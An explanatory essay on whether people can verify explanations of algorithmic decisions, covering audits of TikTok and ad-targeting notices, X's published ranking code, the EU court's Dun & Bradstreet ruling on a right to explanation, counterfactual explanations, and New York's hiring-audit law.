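### A reason that could not be true

Researchers can test TikTok's explanations for the ordinary videos in a feed by creating an automated account and controlling everything it does. If TikTok then cites something the account never did, the explanation is false. Researchers can't learn the correct explanation by buying ads, because no advertiser chooses these videos.

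In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) compared TikTok's explanations for recommended videos with the activity of their own accounts. One account never posted a comment, yet the explanations for 34% of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos". Some other reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, were so general that they appeared in every explanation.

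This could have several innocent causes. Social Media Today pointed out when the feature launched that the notice listed what the reasons "may include", so TikTok had not promised that each one applied. TikTok's software might attach the same stock sentence to any kind of engagement, or might have mixed up the account with another on the same internet connection.

Faulty records might also explain why TikTok cited comments that nobody wrote. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used their rights under European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their automated accounts. The viewing history was almost perfect, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened to accounts that people operated by hand through the website. TikTok's records can therefore be wrong, but lost records would lead TikTok to omit something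 a user had done, not to add comments the user never wrote.

The method detects a false reason only when it refers to an action that the account never took, so the 34% is not an error rate for TikTok's explanations in general. If the account had commented once, the same explanation might have been true, and the researchers could not have told whether the comment influenced the recommendation. Most people who use TikTok normally have taken the actions that their explanations mention, so they cannot tell either.

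### How quickly the findings age

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits, more than three years after the main one. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, another's had disappeared, and TikTok had changed its web pages. TikTok also banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

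The results had changed too. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were 35% similar in the earlier audit, judged by the videos' hashtags, and 10% similar in the new one. Earlier researchers had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had more effect.

That second change may not be real. If TikTok never recorded follows made on its website, the recommender could not have responded to them, and following would appear to have little effect on recommendations, whatever its effect in the app. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the mobile app instead, because few people use the web version that earlier audits relied on.

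The design of the automated accounts also matters. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used a simulated social network to examine how an audit's results depend on the number of friends each account has and the length of its sessions. Mousavi and colleagues' finding that TikTok's explanations cited comments the accounts had never made is less sensitive to such choices, because changing these settings would not make the explanations true. But their figure describes TikTok at one time, and the company may have changed its explanations since.

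### What changed under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, made these notices mandatory. Platforms must give each user "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who saw an advertisement. The largest platforms must also keep a public repository of their advertisements, including the main criteria used to target or exclude any group. These duties are separate from any right to an explanation of a decision such as a loan refusal.

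*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 notices that a browser extension collected from volunteers in Germany. Most came from Facebook and went back as far as 2017. To compare platforms, the researchers sampled 3,500 notices from each and classified every stated reason by its wording.

| Platform | Reasons that gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24" | Reasons that identified where the data came from |
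|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 84% of those the researchers could classify |
| X | 76.8% | About 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | About 15% |

The platforms also differed in whom they held responsible. Instagram separated the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences. X attributed 88.6% of reasons to advertisers and none to its own algorithm. On YouTube, 84% of reasons did not indicate who had made the choice.

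These percentages measure how specific the notices are, not whether they are true or complete. "Aged 18 and over, in Germany" counts as precise, though it describes most people in the country. Facebook's 2023 redesign made its notices clearer about who had chosen what, but less complete, because it removed details such as the user's employer and education.

To test the accuracy of ad explanations, Benzaamia and colleagues created four new YouTube profiles with different privacy settings and ran 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", on each. Eleven advertisements appeared on all four profiles. The reasons given to the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on consistently included "Search Terms". The reasons given to the other three were only the time of day and general location.

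The researchers infer that YouTube used the searches to target every profile but disclosed this to only one. This is probably right, since the same advertisements followed the same searches. But other companies had bought the advertisements, so the researchers didn't know how they were targeted. A campaign could have reached one person through a search term and another because it was open to the whole country. The researchers could have found out whether YouTube's explanations omitted the searches by buying an advertisement targeted only to a single search term.

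The team bought one YouTube campaign to test Google's public repository. They selected only a location, France, which Google requires, and let Google's software optimise the rest. The repository then listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals" as the advertiser's choices. Either Google's software had used the last two and the repository wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or nobody had used them. One campaign can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that an entry can wrongly attribute a decision to the advertiser. The team tried to repeat the test on X, but X took months to consider their application to advertise and had not approved it when the study ended.

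### Reasons that the public record leaves out

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared the notices with the repositories' entries for the same advertisements. Google's repository lacked 46.5% of the reasons that users had seen, and X's lacked 28.9%.

The study found that 205 of the 441 reasons on Google were missing from the repository, but 131 of those were the time of day, for which the repository has no field. A more serious gap is that 33 of the 79 reasons based on users' interests or behaviour had no counterpart there.

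On X, the average understates how often the repository omits reasons other than age, gender and location. Those three made up two-thirds of the reasons and were almost never missing, but about 88% of the others were. The repository omitted 93% of the reasons that referred to an advertiser's own customer data and 99% of those that referred to "lookalikes", people whom the platform judges similar to an existing audience. Meta's repository discloses only age, gender and location, so by the same method it omits about 28% of reasons.

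X's repository may include some of the criteria it appears to omit, because it lists terms such as "computer games" without labels, and the researchers had to guess whether each was an interest, a keyword or something else. They could also match only 1,458 advertisements on X and 189 on Google, which made up just 6% of their YouTube sample. Even so, a regulator who relied on these repositories to look for discrimination would mostly see the least revealing criteria.

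The act also requires the largest platforms to pass an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial accounting. They inspected documents, interviewed staff and watched procedures at a single moment, a method that suits financial records but works poorly for a recommender that keeps changing. Audit firms also checked the same duty in different ways, partly because the act doesn't define terms such as "plain and intelligible language".

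Solarova and colleagues warn that audits can become circular if auditors judge a platform by explanations the platform wrote. An auditor who relied on TikTok's notices, for example, would have accepted as real some comments that were never posted. Solarova and colleagues recommend using automated accounts to avoid this problem. The experience of Mosnar and colleagues suggests that this would work only if auditors repeated the tests regularly and platforms stopped banning accounts used for legitimate research.

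### Publishing the code

A platform can publish the program that makes its recommendations instead of explaining each one. Twitter, now X, did this in March 2023.

The most readable part of that release was a set of weights for different reactions. The system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in each way, multiplied each probability by its weight, and added the results. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, helloai recalls a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and about −369 for a report. A post with a 2% chance of the first and a 0.1% chance of the second would get 1.5 − 0.37, or about 1.1 points, from these two reactions.

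Outsiders could learn from this that one report counted as much as about five such replies, but they could not work out the score of an actual post. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, key parameters, feature lists, model weights and data were absent or abstracted. The figures also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that platforms adjust such weights often and Twitter had already changed the file once since publishing it. The institute accepted that people might use published code to promote their own posts unfairly, but thought platforms had ways to detect this.

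In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) described the release that followed as the complete source code. But in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release a "redacted" version that gives a "pretense" of transparency.

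The system had also become harder to read. LexisNexis quotes xAI, which develops X's models, as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, now does most of the ranking from each user's past activity. In 2023 a reader could find a rule about reports in the code and see how much it counted, but such preferences are now in the transformer's trained weights.

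Readers can still learn some things from X's published code, such as which kinds of data enter the ranking and whether any fixed rules remain. But they have to trust that X's servers run the same program. To check what the system does with a particular post, outsiders would need a working copy with the trained weights and realistic data, so they could change the post and see whether its rank moved.

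## Does a legal right to an explanation give people something they can check?

People who can't test a company's system may still have a legal right to ask how it treated them. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online loan application. Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally also lets them give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

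### A dispute over one phrase

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "meaningful information" included an explanation of the particular decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not. A credit bureau can tell people in advance that it calculates scores from income and payment history. It can tell an applicant which of her data it used and how much each item counted only after it has scored her. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required only the general explanation that can be given in advance. The regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. An earlier draft had included a right to such an explanation, and lawmakers appear to have dropped it on purpose.

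*Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, by Selbst and Powles, replied later that year that Article 15 creates a right to an explanation whether or not it uses the word. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who probably has no technical training. It should at least let her use her other rights, for example by showing whether she has a claim for discrimination. The bank in Martens and colleagues' example, which hid that its model would have approved a man, would fail that standard.

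If "solely" automated means that nobody took part, a company could avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. Both sides left this problem open, though Selbst and Powles cite draft guidelines in which European data protection authorities said that a token gesture would not count as human involvement.

### Refused a €10 phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of this dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

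CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its logic. The company appealed. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain sociodemographic data about her equal weight, and it claimed that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had not told her enough. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had met its duty, even though it had told her nothing more.

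The explanation also showed clear signs of being false. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

A Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
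- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's. A company could invent a formula that produced one person's score, but it would be much harder to invent one that also produced everyone else's.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

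This largely vindicates Selbst and Powles, but it does not give CK a way to check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can verify it. The Court of Justice answered this together with other questions and did not require that the recipient be able to verify the information. The formula and other people's scores would have been the best evidence to check the explanation against, but a formula alone would not satisfy the duty to explain, and the scores are other people's personal data.

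Companies that claim trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that countries may not decide such cases in advance. CK is entitled to a true explanation in plain language, but she may have to rely on the authority or court to confirm that it is true. By the time of the ruling, she had waited more than five years since the federal court's decision, and the case still had to return to Vienna.

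### Newer duties in Europe and older ones in America

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person was involved in the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decisions significantly affect someone. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This would help an applicant whose loan officer considered a model's score before refusing, a case that the GDPR may not cover. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, while the developer only has to supply the information needed for it.

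Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including those for systems used in credit assessment and employment.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its start date does not seem to have changed. But the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the developer's duty to supply instructions. A bank could therefore argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

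American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the current regulation, the notice has to state the principal reasons, generally no more than four. Saying that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or the bank's internal standards isn't enough. In 2022 the federal consumer bureau published guidance that using a complex model doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The guidance can be withdrawn, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

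These notices give applicants something to check. Someone who reads that her card balances are too high for her credit limits can compare this with her credit report and correct a mistake. But she still can't tell whether her balances were among the four things that counted most.

### Two true answers to the same question

Counterfactual explanations appeal to lawyers because a company can provide them without revealing its model. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, co-wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which proposes them as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. The Court of Justice has since made them more attractive by saying that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

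To produce one, software searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version and f is the model's score, the software looks for the x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), provided that f(x′) reaches the score needed for approval

Suppose a bank's score is income minus twice existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and it approves anyone who scores at least 16. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000.

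| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 20 = 10 | Refuse |
| Income rises to £36,000 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Approve |
| Debt falls to £7,000 | 30 − 14 = 16 | Approve |

Both changes would win approval, and which is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. In pounds, the change in debt is smaller, at £3,000 against £6,000 for income. Another common method divides each change by the standard deviation, which measures how much applicants typically differ. If the standard deviation is £12,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the change in income is smaller, at half a standard deviation against three-quarters. Neither method is wrong, and the bank can choose between them.

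The choice could affect whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose her former husband borrowed £3,000 of the debt on a joint account. If the bank tells her about the debt, she can argue that this part should not count, and she would get the loan if she won. If it tells her that she needed to earn £36,000, she has nothing to dispute. Under the European ruling she should at least learn that the bank used her debts, but she might not learn that she would have got the loan without those £3,000.

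### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such choices make post-hoc explanations unsuitable for legal disputes. Most research on explanations assumes that engineers are repairing their own model and want the most informative explanation they can get. Most legal discussion concerns situations like that of a bank that might face a discrimination claim and would prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it.

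One argument starts from the purposes lawmakers give for explanations, which are to build trust and to let people contest decisions or do better next time. All of these require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and explanation methods often disagree. A bank explaining its decision chooses the explanation method, the method's settings and the model itself. Outsiders can rule out an absurd choice, but they have no principle for deciding which of several sensible ones is correct.

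The number of possible counterfactual explanations grows quickly with the number of features. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a standard set of German credit data with 20 features. The explanations also depend on the choice of model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for gradient boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. Companies can also deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent.

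The argument is strongest as a warning that a bank can choose which explanation to give. Some explanations can still be checked in principle. Running the bank's model once would show whether "an income of £36,000 would have been enough" is true. But an applicant can't run that test, and it would not reveal that the bank had withheld the more useful statement about debt.

### Letting someone test the model

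The law could instead give a regulator the means to check, such as the right to submit invented applications to the bank's model and see the results. Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator with this power no longer needs the bank's explanations. It could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in gender and count how often the decisions differ. The bank has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal discrimination, so they advise examiners to ignore the explanations and test the decisions.

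This is good advice for finding discrimination across many applicants, but calling the explanations "useless" goes too far for an individual dispute. In CK's case, what Dun & Bradstreet told her became evidence against the company because it indicated that her credit standing was good, which contradicted the refusal. A court can compare a specific statement with the facts, even if the statement turns out to be false.

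Sworn records could make such comparisons more reliable. A bank could keep an exact copy of the model and the applicant's data from the day of the decision, and an employee could confirm under oath that they produced that decision. Without the copy, the bank might have changed its model by the time anyone tested it, and the test would be poor evidence about the original refusal. An oath would also make it riskier to give a knowingly false explanation.

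Even with records and testing, a bank could still choose the least useful true reason. A law could require it to list every change that would have led to approval on its own, which would reveal both income and debt in the example. But the list could be empty in cases like the one Shanklin and colleagues raise, where either of two bad factors is enough for the penalty. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion has to forbid black boxes and require readable models. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in such disputes.

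European data protection authorities already have the power to demand any information they need from a company, but it is less settled what they should test and how much evidence is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds the same gap in New York City's rules for auditing hiring software. The rules specify which statistics an auditor must calculate, but not how the auditor gets access to the system, what other evidence to collect, or whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision.

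### What New York employers disclosed

New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must pay for an independent audit every year and publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that they must also tell candidates about the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. This is much less than an explanation of why someone was rejected, but outsiders can look for the documents.

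The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

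The 95% of employers for which no audit report was found may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether this applies. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them would have to publish an audit. With 18 reports, compliance would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool and 6% if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual number. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing document can't be counted as a violation. Some employers may also have sent their notices by email or put them where the students didn't look.

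Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them, because the maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

More reports appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 by early November 2024. But an audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, cast doubt on whether anyone was checking them properly. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

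The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer, and that the law allows the department to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. *Null Compliance* maintained that the department had no such investigative powers. The low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying, partly because few applicants could have known they had anything to complain about.

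### Seeing a system and changing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, argue that being able to see a system does not mean being able to change it. New York's law is an example because it imposes no obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.6 can decide not to apply. She can also ask for a different assessment, but according to *Null Compliance* the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. She would have to find the report first, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

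CK, by contrast, had a right under the GDPR to contest the decision as well as a right to information, so an honest explanation could have led to a change. She lacked that explanation, even with a final court ruling in her favour, because the responsible authority did not enforce the ruling. American credit notices are a partial counterexample to Ananny and Crawford's warning, since an applicant who spots a false entry in her credit report can have it corrected and apply again.

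Publication in New York also let the comptroller's staff compare the city's reviews with the reports. But the comptroller could only make recommendations. The city accepted 10 of the 13 in full and promised better training, clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller's staff had found.
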